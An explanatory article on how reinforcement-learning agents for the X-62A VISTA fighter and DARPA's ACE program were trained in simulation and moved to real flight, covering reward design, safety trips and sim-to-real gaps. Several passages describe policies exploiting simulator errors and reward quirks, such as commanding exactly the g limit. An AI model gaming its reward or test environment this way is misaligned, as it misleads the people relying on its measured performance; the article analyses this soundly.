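# Training the X-62A's AI Agents in Simulation and Transferring Them to Real Flight

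## The aircraft, the programs and the problem of transfer

The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight controls can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and since December 2022 they have also taken commands from machine-learning software. This software, called an agent, receives the state of the aircraft and its surroundings and issues flight commands. Developers train the agents in simulators, where a crash does no damage, and then load them into the jet. Moving an agent from a simulator to a real machine is called sim-to-real transfer. It has long been difficult in robotics, and doing it in a fast jet with two people on board is demanding.

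### One aircraft, two programs

Only one X-62A exists. It first flew in April 1992 as the NF-16D, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, and it later became a mainstay of test-pilot training. By 2001 it had also simulated other vehicles, including the F-22 fighter and the X-38, a prototype crew-return spacecraft (Thurling and Landers, *VISTA*, 2001).

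Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that the Air Force renamed the aircraft in June 2021 and finished a large upgrade in 2022, which added three software suites and far more computing power. Calspan, a flight-research company that supports the aircraft's operations, supplied an updated VISTA Simulation System. Lockheed Martin supplied the Model Following Algorithm and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), according to its *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). In October 2022, Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) still gave the date for full integration of SACS as November, a month before the first agents flew.

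Those agents came from two programs. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 to develop air combat autonomy that pilots would trust. It chose to work on the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), whose agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. AFRL describes AACO's goal as an advanced autopilot that can fly, navigate, gather intelligence and fight at long range.

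According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) put their own agents on the aircraft for ACE. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, whose agent won DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020. APL also built simulation environments for the program and the software that connects all the developers' agents to the jet. The Test Pilot School's research division managed the aircraft.

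DARPA had planned to fly the agents on subscale aircraft first but dropped that phase once the X-62A became available, so the agents went directly from simulated F-16s to a full-size one. DARPA's program manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, estimated that this saved a year or more.

### Reinforcement learning, and why it needs a simulator

The usual way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning: trial and error in pursuit of a numerical score. Time runs in small steps. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ (its own speed and attitude, say, and the opponent's position), chooses an action $a_t$, and collects a reward $r_t$, which may be negative. The function that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi$. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

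$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This is the expected discounted sum of rewards over an engagement of $T$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With ten decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that varies between engagements: the starting positions, the opponent's moves, and the aircraft's responses, which the simulator determines during training.

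What an agent observes and which actions it can take are design choices. The Air Force test pilot Gregory Search writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. He adds that they received the opponent's state directly, probably as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a pilot in combat would depend on radar and other sensors. By April 2026, an agent had also flown the X-62A using live infrared data, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated the X-62A under the control of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. This network had a different set of actions, commanding the throttle lever, the roll rate and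 the normal load factor, which is the number of g's the pilot feels.

Neither arrangement lets the network move the control surfaces directly. The F-16's designers made the airframe unstable for agility, so its flight control computer has to correct it continuously. A pilot's stick movement is a request to that computer. *Search* cites earlier work as evidence that an agent controlling the surfaces directly would probably fail.

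Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials. Shield AI reports in *Autonomy for the World* that it runs millions of simulated dogfights per day. By contrast, the agents flew the X-62A for a little over 17 hours in total in December 2022, by Lockheed Martin's count, and Thurling and Landers gave one or two flights a day as the aircraft's normal pace. Cost and time rule out training in the air, and it would also be unsafe, because a new policy starts from more or less random weights and learns to avoid the ground largely by crashing. In a simulator, a crash ends the run and another begins. The X-62A simulation that Molnar and colleagues used stopped whenever the aircraft broke any of a set of limits, including those on angle of attack, sideslip, roll rate, load factor, speed and the movement of its control surfaces.

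### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behavior or performance in simulation and in the real world. The policy and the reward stay the same while the dynamics change, so $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ differ.

The aerodynamic model is the first place to look for a mismatch between an aircraft's simulated and real flight. Lift, drag and the turning effect of each control surface vary with speed, altitude and angle of attack, and no simulator reproduces them exactly in all conditions. The X-62A model in Molnar and colleagues' work is good by the standards of the field. Its developers used flight-test data to fit a linear model with time delays at each of several flight conditions, then stitched these models together. A hard maneuver can still take the aircraft into conditions where no one collected data.

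Sensors, computers and hydraulic actuators also each add delay, and an aircraft rolling at 180 degrees per second turns a further 18 degrees in a tenth of a second. A policy trained without this delay will correct too late and then too much. Real sensors add noise to the agent's observations, and wind disturbs the aircraft in ways that many simulators omit. Other effects are missing because developers didn't think to model them or left them out to keep the simulator fast.

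Flights of the X-62A in September 2024 give a measured example. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a conventional safety filter that supervised a human pilot, so their result concerns the aircraft and its model and has no bearing on how well any agent flew. They described the load factor $N_z$ by a simple lag behind the commanded value $u_z$:

$$\dot N_z = \frac{1}{\tau_z}(u_z - N_z)$$

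Under this equation, the load factor approaches a steady command without exceeding it, so capping the command should also cap the real load factor. The team set the cap at 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard, the command stayed at the cap, but the measured load factor exceeded it by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the real actuators, which are much more complicated than a first-order lag.

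An overshoot of that size was harmless with a human pilot, but reinforcement learning can increase its effect, because training searches for whatever scores well in the simulator, including behavior that scores well only because of the simulator's errors. A policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$. If developers compare a thousand policies with random errors, some raising the score and some lowering it, the policy with the best simulated score is likely to be one whose error raised its score. Training repeats this selection at every update, and nothing in the algorithm distinguishes a sound tactic from one that exploits a flaw in the simulator's equations.

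A hypothetical agent that trains on the lag equation above and loses points for exceeding 4 g will learn to command exactly 4 g in every hard turn, because doing so carries no risk in simulation. On the real aircraft, the same commands would repeatedly break the limit. An agent might also learn to slam the stick from side to side if the simulated actuators respond instantly and never wear.

Developers can address this with a better model, with penalties for rough control, or with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. With the X-62A, they also have the unusual option of making the aircraft behave more like the simulator.

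### From the agent's command to the control surfaces

In the ACE flights, each agent ran inside the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), software that APL wrote to connect every developer's agent to the aircraft in the same way. "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A," said Mike Avera, the program's technical lead at APL, in a Johns Hopkins APL press release. APL also built the simulated weapons, the communication links that keep the pilots and ground team informed, and the software that monitors for breaches of the training rules, which pilots follow for safety in practice combat.

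SACS comes next. It passes the aircraft's state to the controlling software and converts the commands that come back into a form the aircraft can use. In the safety-filter flights, Singletary and colleagues sent it a load factor and a roll rate. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate and passed the roll rate through unchanged, and lower layers of software calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

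A simulated aircraft sits between SACS and those surfaces. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, explained that agents send commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model of VISTA" (TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*). In outline, model following uses an onboard computer to run the equations of a chosen aircraft, calculate how that aircraft would respond to the command, and move the real surfaces so that the X-62A responds the same way, with corrections for errors the sensors detect. The surface commands then go through the F-16's own digital flight control computer to the actuators. The older system of 2001 mostly worked by feeding the aircraft's measured motion back through adjustable gains, which changed how the airframe seemed to respond. Thurling and Landers already noted that model following could cover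 the whole flight envelope, including nonlinear behavior.

This chain may narrow the gap. If developers train a policy on an aircraft model and the X-62A follows that model closely, the dynamics in flight are roughly the same as those in training. The remaining difference is the X-62A's error in following the model. For the December 2022 flights, the engineers had it mimic an F-16, according to AFRL, though it could equally have mimicked an MQ-20 drone.

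The X-62A can imitate a model only in maneuvers that its own wings, engine and actuators can perform. In 2001 the simulation system worked only between +6.8 and −2.44 g and up to 16 degrees angle of attack, whereas a standard F-16 can pull 9 g. It controlled five of an aircraft's six degrees of freedom. Thurling and Landers also warned that the real actuators add delay to whatever aircraft the system imitates. The approach does not cover gusts, sensor noise or a human opponent's behavior. DARPA reported no major issues in the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and Shield AI's engineers also found that simulator and flight do not match exactly.

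Because the X-62A is built to follow a model, an agent that does well on it has passed an easier test than one that does well on an ordinary F-16, which is not built that way.

### Safety trips, the crew and quick changes of software

Col. James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, has said that there is no civil or military route for certifying a machine-learning agent as flight-critical software. According to Edwards Air Force Base, flying with such agents had been off limits because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A can fly with an uncertified agent because the aircraft's safety does not depend on the agent.

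The main protection is a system of safety trips that dates from the 1990s and that the 2022 upgrade left unchanged. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot for ACE and called the experience "disconcerting", because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse. Gray said that every test so far had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

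The safety pilot can also disengage the agent at any time. Thurling and Landers describe a layout in which the pilot in command sits in the rear cockpit with all the primary controls, and the "customer" sits in front with little responsibility for flying the jet. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in front on his May 2024 flight, with the safety pilot behind him.

An airworthiness review establishes that an aircraft is safe to fly in a given configuration, and a change to flight-critical software would normally require a new one. The X-62A's experimental software is not flight-critical. Even a very bad agent should at worst set off a trip, so the case for safety depends on the trips and the pilot, which stay the same when the agent changes. Thurling and Landers made this argument in 2001 about the simulation computers, which engineers could reprogram in under an hour with little paperwork.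 AFRL now makes the same argument about agents. The AACO team could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". Breaking Defense (2023) notes that this holds for any company's software.

The published turnaround times differ because they measure different tasks. Engineers could switch between the ACE and AACO software on the aircraft in minutes. Getting an updated agent into flight took as little as 14 hours in some cases, according to Hatch (2023) in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*.

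Comparing the X-62A with an aircraft that lacks its trips and crew makes their value easier to see. In July 2023, the Air Force began flying agents trained by reinforcement learning on the XQ-58A, a remotely piloted drone. Its flight computer clipped each command to a permitted range and switched the agent off at set speed and altitude limits. Bowers and Thomas (2024) examined this design in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* and found that clipping could not prevent unsafe combinations of permitted commands or growing oscillations across successive commands. Testers also could not easily change the switch-off limits, so they could check that the limits worked only by flying the drone to the actual speeds and altitudes at which the agent was meant to switch off.

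## Training in simulation: the AlphaDogfight Trials and the agents that followed

All four developers whose agents flew the X-62A for ACE in December 2022 had taken part in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held in simulation in 2019 and 2020. EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Heron Systems (later part of Shield AI) competed, and APL ran the event. None of the four has published a full description of how it trained the agents that flew. Lockheed Martin, which came second in the trials and had no agent on those first flights, has published a full description of how it trained its contest entry, and this is the best available guide to how such agents work.

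### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the trials as a first step toward ACE, to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. It chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the teams' methods ranged from pure machine learning to expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

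APL built the arena, called the Coliseum, around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves. Every agent flew the same simulated F-16, and its only weapon was a gun. The gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet:

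$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

A shot from 500 feet did damage five times as fast as one from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, whether from gunfire or from descending below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

APL also supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed. "BUD FSM" recognized the state of the fight and picked a scripted response. The best, "AlphaMav0", learned by self-play, which means fighting copies of itself. The agent in training fought frozen copies of earlier agents kept in the Coliseum, meeting the stronger ones more often. Once it won a large enough share of its fights, a copy of it joined the collection and the process began again.

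The teams faced APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, then competed against one another in an online scrimmage that May. In the finals of August 18–20, 2020, Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger", and won all five engagements. It won the first four quickly with accurate shots as the two aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger survived those early passes by maneuvering hard out of the agent's plane of motion. DIGIT points out that the pilot could change tactics between fights, while the agent could not learn during the match.

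Heron had used only reinforcement learning. Aviation Today (2020) quotes Heron engineer Benjamin Bell on the decision to have the agent issue about 10 commands a second when most rivals seemed to issue about 50. The slower rate made the flying smoother. The agent also had to line up a shot it could hold, because it had fewer chances to correct its aim.

Lockheed Martin's agent, which was trained quite differently from Heron's, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course, so the result did not depend on Heron's particular design. In *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of slides for a 2021 conference, Col. Dan Javorsek, who then managed ACE, stressed that the teams had needed only months and no technical breakthroughs (Javorsek, 2021).

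### What the agents had that a pilot would not

At every step the agents received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor noise and even when the opponent was behind them. A pilot has to look for the other aircraft and estimate what it is doing. APL tried to compensate by showing Banger the opponent's distance and closing speed, with a marker for its direction, but The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight* still describes the pilot as having a distinct disadvantage, partly because of the headset's low resolution. DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the contest's unrealistic features. The agents still received the opponent's state directly when they moved to the X-62A.

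The simulated gun also favored the agents. A real cannon has limited ammunition, and its shells take time to arrive, so a pilot must aim ahead of a moving target. In the trials, an aircraft only had to point its nose to within a degree of the opponent, which is much easier for software that has exact coordinates.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that Heron's winning agent made head-on gun attacks that sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, which pilots may not do in training. Lt. Col. Hefron later told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, that the early simulations had no rules against breaking the airplane by overloading it. Developers added these rules before the live dogfights. DIGIT, however, reports that Heron's agent had to stay within what a human could do in an F-16, including limits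 on g. The two accounts may concern different simulations or different limits.

The contest also left out missiles, radar and any third aircraft. Heron's developers named wind and more complex control systems among the difficulties they expected in real aircraft.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had two layers. The lower layer held three policies, each able to fly a whole fight alone, and the upper layer was a policy selector that chose which one was in control.

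The low-level policies observed the altitude, attitude, velocity and rotation of both aircraft, along with the distance and direction to the opponent. They also received details of their own aircraft, such as its accelerations, engine thrust and control surface positions, and the change in many of these values over the previous fifth of a second. The selector received fewer inputs. Neither layer received either aircraft's health, which later caused problems.

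The active policy sent four numbers to the simulated F-16's flight control system 50 times a second, one each for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The aileron command corresponds to moving the stick sideways, and the elevator command to moving it fore and aft.

#### Rewards

The Coliseum rewarded an agent only for doing damage. An untrained agent may never get its nose within a degree of a moving opponent, so it gets no reward and learns nothing. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress toward the goal. DeMay and colleagues at APL warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behavior and can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They preferred a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and approaches the real one. Lockheed Martin used both reward shaping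 and a curriculum.

Its rewards depended mainly on two angles. The track angle $\theta$ measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The adverse angle $\phi$ is 0 degrees when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when it is directly in front. Dividing each by 180 gives $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\phi$, which run from 0 to 1.

The first low-level policy, "control zone", learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. The main term in its reward was

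$$r_{\text{position}} = (\bar\theta - 2)\,S(\bar\phi) - \bar\theta + 1$$

where $S$ is a smooth switch that goes from 0 to 1 as $\phi$ passes 90 degrees. When the agent is well behind the opponent, $S$ is close to 0 and the reward is about $1 - \bar\theta$, which is highest when the nose points straight at the target. When the agent is well in front, $S$ is close to 1 and the reward is about −1 wherever the nose points. A head-on attack therefore scored as badly on this term as having the opponent on one's tail. Further terms rewarded closing in from behind and aiming the gun, and penalized entering the opponent's gun cone, overshooting and flying low.

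For the other two policies, the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter", the team replaced the position term with a penalty on the track angle alone, $-\bar\theta^{4/9}$. With $\phi$ removed from that term, these policies learned to attack from any side, including head-on. The aggressive shooter received more reward for close shots, while the conservative shooter received the same reward across the gun's effective range. Both trained mostly from positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its sights. These fights end almost immediately, so the team gave each aircraft ten times its normal health to collect more data from them.

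The selector's reward depended mostly on aiming at the opponent and staying out of its sights, with two smaller penalties for track angle and low flying.

#### Learning algorithm

All four networks learned by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices in that state, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the policy exploring alternatives instead of converging on the first maneuver that works.

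The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Training adjusts the critic to bring this estimate closer to the reward that came next plus the critic's estimate for the following state. It then adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimates. The algorithm can reuse old experience, up to five million stored steps in this case, which helped because JSBSim was slow to run.

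Each low-level policy network had a single hidden layer of 12,288 units, and the selector network had one of 7,168. All used a discount factor of 0.99, but the selector made only 10 decisions a second, so its future rewards were discounted more slowly over time. A reward two seconds away was worth about 82% of an immediate one for the selector and about 37% for a low-level policy.

#### One decision

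Suppose PHANG-MAN is 2,000 feet behind an opponent that is turning left, and PHANG-MAN's nose is 10 degrees off target. The selector uses its observation to produce three numbers, one for each low-level policy. The control-zone policy's number is the largest, so that policy flies the aircraft for the next five steps, a tenth of a second.

At the first step, the control-zone policy receives its own, longer observation, truncated to six decimal places. The network turns this into four numbers, truncated to two decimal places, for example 0.42 of full left stick, 0.65 of full back stick, no rudder and full throttle. The simulated flight control system converts them into movements of the control surfaces. JSBSim calculates the resulting forces, advances the simulation by a fiftieth of a second and returns a new observation. After five such steps the selector chooses again, and as the nose comes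 onto the target it may switch to one of the shooters.

#### Training and results

The team first trained the low-level policies separately, for up to a month, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. If both layers had trained together, the selector would have had to learn to choose among policies that were still changing.

PHANG-MAN first trained against easy scripted opponents. When it won more often than it lost, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent and imitations of other teams' agents, until there were thirty. Opponents it struggled against were selected more often, but each opponent kept at least a 0.2% chance of selection.

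Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions in 300 fights each. The version they entered in the finals won 191 and lost 57, a margin of 134, compared with 52 for the first version. All the opponents were Lockheed Martin's own, and of kinds the agent had met in training. The results show steady improvement, but they are weak evidence of how the agent would do against unfamiliar kinds of opponent.

PHANG-MAN lost 4–16 to Heron's agent, an unfamiliar opponent. PHANG-MAN landed 7% more shots, but from farther away, and it seemed to break off its attacks inside 800 feet while Heron's agent continued to attack. Pope and colleagues suspect this was because the tenfold health used in training made surviving for the next pass seem more valuable than finishing the fight. They add that the agent had no information about its opponent's health, so it could not tell when it was about to win.

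The published reward formulas suggest another cause. In the selector's reward, the value of aiming at the opponent drops to half at 1,000 feet and to about 2% at 800 feet, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights is still close to full strength at 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, the agent therefore earned almost no reward for aiming but still risked a large penalty, even though the contest awarded the most damage at that range. DeMay and colleagues warned about this kind of side effect.

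The team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different models of graphics processor, probably because of rounding. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss or the reverse, so the team cut the observations and actions to a fixed number of decimal places. The finding matters for transfer because the errors in an aerodynamic model are far larger than one part in a million, although a changed result in one fight need not mean a lower win rate over many.

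Nothing in PHANG-MAN's training prepared it for such errors. Pope and colleagues left domain randomization, imperfect information and other aircraft models to future work, as steps toward flying on real aircraft.

### What is public about the agents that flew

DARPA (2020) said that ACE's developers would build on the algorithms from the trials. Johns Hopkins APL made the simulated fights harder. By its account, two friendly F-16s worked together against one enemy in a February 2021 scrimmage, with a longer-range missile as well as the gun. APL also extended the environment to two-against-two fights and added safety considerations.

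Shield AI has published the most about training the agents that flew. It runs millions of simulated dogfights a day, in which a league system pits the best agents against increasingly capable opponents. Fighter pilots and aerospace engineers help set the training objectives. Heron had already used a league for the trials, with more than 100 agents that differed in their goals, network designs and the way they controlled the aircraft.

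Hefron gave a similar picture of ACE as a whole, saying that the agents taught themselves over "billions" of simulations rather than learning from pilots' engagement reports. His figure could count either whole fights or individual decisions, since a developer running three million fights a day would pass a billion in a year. According to DIGIT, Heron's contest agent went through more than 4 billion simulations, and *AI Versus Ace*, an account of the match, equates 4 billion dogfights with roughly 12 years of experience. Each dogfight would then last only about a tenth of a second. The 4 billion probably counts decisions, because at Heron's 10 commands a second, that many decisions would take 12.7 years. For comparison, a single PHANG-MAN training run involved tens of thousands of fights.

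Even less information is available about AACO. AFRL says it trained the agents with high-performance computing and simulation, then flew them to check how far live flight differed from the simulator.

Search reports that a joint team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined ACE in 2022 and within six months had prepared a "liquid time-constant network" for live flight. This network has internal memory, and its units respond faster or slower depending on their input. Search also reports that other ACE training could take years, and that teams sometimes had to give up exploring new algorithms to stay on schedule.

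EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI, APL and AFRL have not published the learning algorithms, network sizes or reward functions for the agents they flew, or how much they varied the simulator's physics during training. The closest thing to a technical paper from any of these developers is DeMay and colleagues' account of the trials, which explains how APL trained its practice opponents.

It is also uncertain how much of each agent was learned. Shield AI says it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", as one of several techniques. The Decoder reports that Heron's rivals in the trials had tried combining learning with hand-written expert systems. The article does not name those rivals, but they included EpiSci and PhysicsAI. Any of the flown agents may therefore contain hand-written rules. The more an agent's flying depends on such rules, the weaker a successful flight is as evidence that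 a learned policy can transfer from a simulator to a real aircraft.

### What a league can and cannot fix

An agent that trains against a single opponent learns tactics that may fail against anyone who flies differently. In plain self-play, an agent fights only its latest copy and can forget how to beat older styles. In Lockheed Martin's tests, an agent's results varied with its opponent's style. The conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights against the team's most aggressive agents but only 22 against the most defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter did slightly better against the defensive ones.

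A league addresses this by averaging over many opponents. If $\mu$ is an opponent and $f_{\text{sim}}$ stands for the simulator's physics, league training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \text{league}}\left[J(\pi, \mu, f_{\text{sim}})\right]$$

Every fight uses the same $f_{\text{sim}}$, even though the opponent varies. If the simulated F-16 loses too little speed in a hard turn, it does so for every agent in the league, so no opponent will expose the error. Agents that turn too hard will win more often and become more common in the league, and each new agent will have to turn harder still to compete.

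Varied opponents help a little by forcing the agent into a wider range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes. An agent that has trained in these conditions is less likely to behave erratically when it meets them in flight. But it still learns how the aircraft responds in those conditions from the simulator. To prepare it for an aircraft that responds differently from the simulated one, developers have to vary $f_{\text{sim}}$ too, which is called domain randomization, or correct it with flight data.

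In 2021, well before the first flight, Colonel Javorsek said that earlier attempts to bring AI into the real world had produced some systems that relied too heavily on artifacts of their simulations, according to SlashGear's *DARPA Air Combat Evolution Program Is On Track For Live Flights*.

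## The first flights and the dogfights, 2022 to 2024

The agents that won simulated dogfights in 2020 were not ready for a real F-16. According to Lt. Col. Hefron, the early simulations lacked structural limits. Developers added these before live flying began. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent that beat a human pilot in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

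The ACE team also trained and tested its agents to avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey the training rules, and shoot only where a pilot would be allowed to, according to a Defense Department update in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes Col. Valpiani as saying that testers checked this compliance in simulation and then in flight.

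### Shield AI's tests before flight

Shield AI tested its agents first in detailed physics simulations, then in hardware-in-the-loop tests on real aircraft hardware, and finally in supervised flight. The hardware stage can expose faults that a pure simulation misses, such as messages that arrive late or a neural network that runs too slowly on the aircraft's computer.

To qualify for flight, an agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started on offense and die in fewer than 10% of those it started on defense. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed the gun. A fight would stop if an aircraft descended below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

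The percentages are hard to interpret because Shield AI does not describe the opponents. Almost any agent can kill an opponent that flies straight and level, and an agent can survive on defense by running away.

The safety limits changed the task. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the floor was 1,000 feet and the gun did the most damage at a range of 500 feet. Under the contest's damage formula, an agent that stays at least 1,000 feet from its opponent can do at most 80% of the maximum damage. It also has to give up the very close head-on attacks that Heron's agent had used.

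### Skipping the subscale aircraft

In 2020, DARPA planned to move the agents from simulation to subscale unmanned aircraft, and then to full-scale aircraft in 2023. The subscale aircraft would have included propeller-driven and jet-powered models, according to The War Zone. The full-scale aircraft was to be an L-39 jet trainer, which Johns Hopkins APL expected to face real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024.

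A small drone can crash without hurting a crew, but it is lighter than an F-16 and responds differently. Developers would probably have had to train policies for the drone, then retrain them for the jet. The X-62A's safety trips and safety pilot provided protection, and the aircraft could imitate the F-16 that the agents had trained on. However, APL also began putting algorithms on its own subscale aircraft in 2021 to reduce risk.

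Hefron's estimate that the change saved "a year or more" compares the program with how long it would have taken without the change. The gain is smaller when measured against the 2020 plan. The agents first flew a full-scale jet in December 2022, at most about a year early, and faced a crewed opponent in September 2023, roughly when the L-39 was due to do so. The estimate makes more sense if the original schedule had already slipped. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*, Col. Javorsek still expected subscale flights in late 2021.

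### December 2022: a real aircraft and simulated opponents

AFRL reports that the X-62A made 12 flights under the control of ACE and AACO agents between December 1 and 16, 2022. The ACE agents dogfought computer-generated opponents that were also AI agents. The AACO agents fought a simulated adversary one-on-one beyond visual range. Engineers could swap the two programs' agents in minutes, so pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours.

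Each flight included many test points. For ACE, the team varied the starting conditions, the opponents and the simulated weapons. The agents also had to stay inside the real boundaries of the airspace.

These flights tested only part of the transfer problem because the opponent was simulated. The X-62A's motion, sensors and delays were real, but the opponent's position was known exactly and its behavior could be the same as in training. If an agent flew worse than it had in the simulator, engineers could look first at the aircraft and its connection to the agent.

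Hefron told DARPA that the differences from simulation were to be expected, but DARPA did not publish what they were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the aircraft turned more slowly than its model, or whether the agents overcorrected or won fewer fights. After the 2023 dogfights, Hefron told reporters that gaps remained between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

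### Fly-fix-fly

Shield AI's engineers revised their agents between flights instead of waiting for a formal test event, a practice they call fly-fix-fly. After a flight, they asked the test pilots whether the agent had made the right decisions at the right time, how it had handled an unpredictable opponent, and whether the pilots could anticipate what it would do.

In early test flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that based closing speed on the distance to the target, and engineers added it to the training as a constraint. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety in later tests but gives no figures.

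It does not explain how the engineers wrote the constraint either. One way would be to add a penalty to the reward. In the example below, all the numbers are invented. If $d$ is the range in feet (1,000 or more) and $c$ is the closure in feet per second, the rule might allow a closure of up to

$$c_{\max}(d) = \frac{d - 1000}{10}$$

and penalize the agent at each step for any excess:

$$r_{\text{closure}} = -0.002\,\max\left(0,\; c - c_{\max}(d)\right)$$

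Suppose that the agent also earns 0.5 at each step for keeping its gun on the target, and that it approaches at a constant 250 feet per second.

| Range (ft) | Allowed closure (ft/s) | Excess (ft/s) | Penalty | Reward left per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

An agent that slows to the allowed closure keeps the full 0.5, so training pushes the policy toward a gentler approach. With a weight much smaller than 0.002, the agent would still rush in for a quick kill despite the penalty, and with a much larger one it might hang back, as PHANG-MAN seemed to do inside 800 feet.

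The fix changed the goal of training, not the simulated physics, although Shield AI presents this case as an example of bridging the gap between simulation and flight. The same problem could arise in a perfect simulation of the F-16, because training doesn't encourage gentle approaches unless the reward does. Real delays and noise may have made the fast approaches worse, but the case is still better evidence that pilots noticed something missing from the reward than that engineers corrected an error in the aerodynamics.

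Engineers could also use flight data to correct the simulator's physics. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024), the aircraft's operators say they put data from real flights back into the simulator, where the agents learned from it. AFRL says flight data improved both the algorithms and the vehicle models. Neither source names a parameter that changed.

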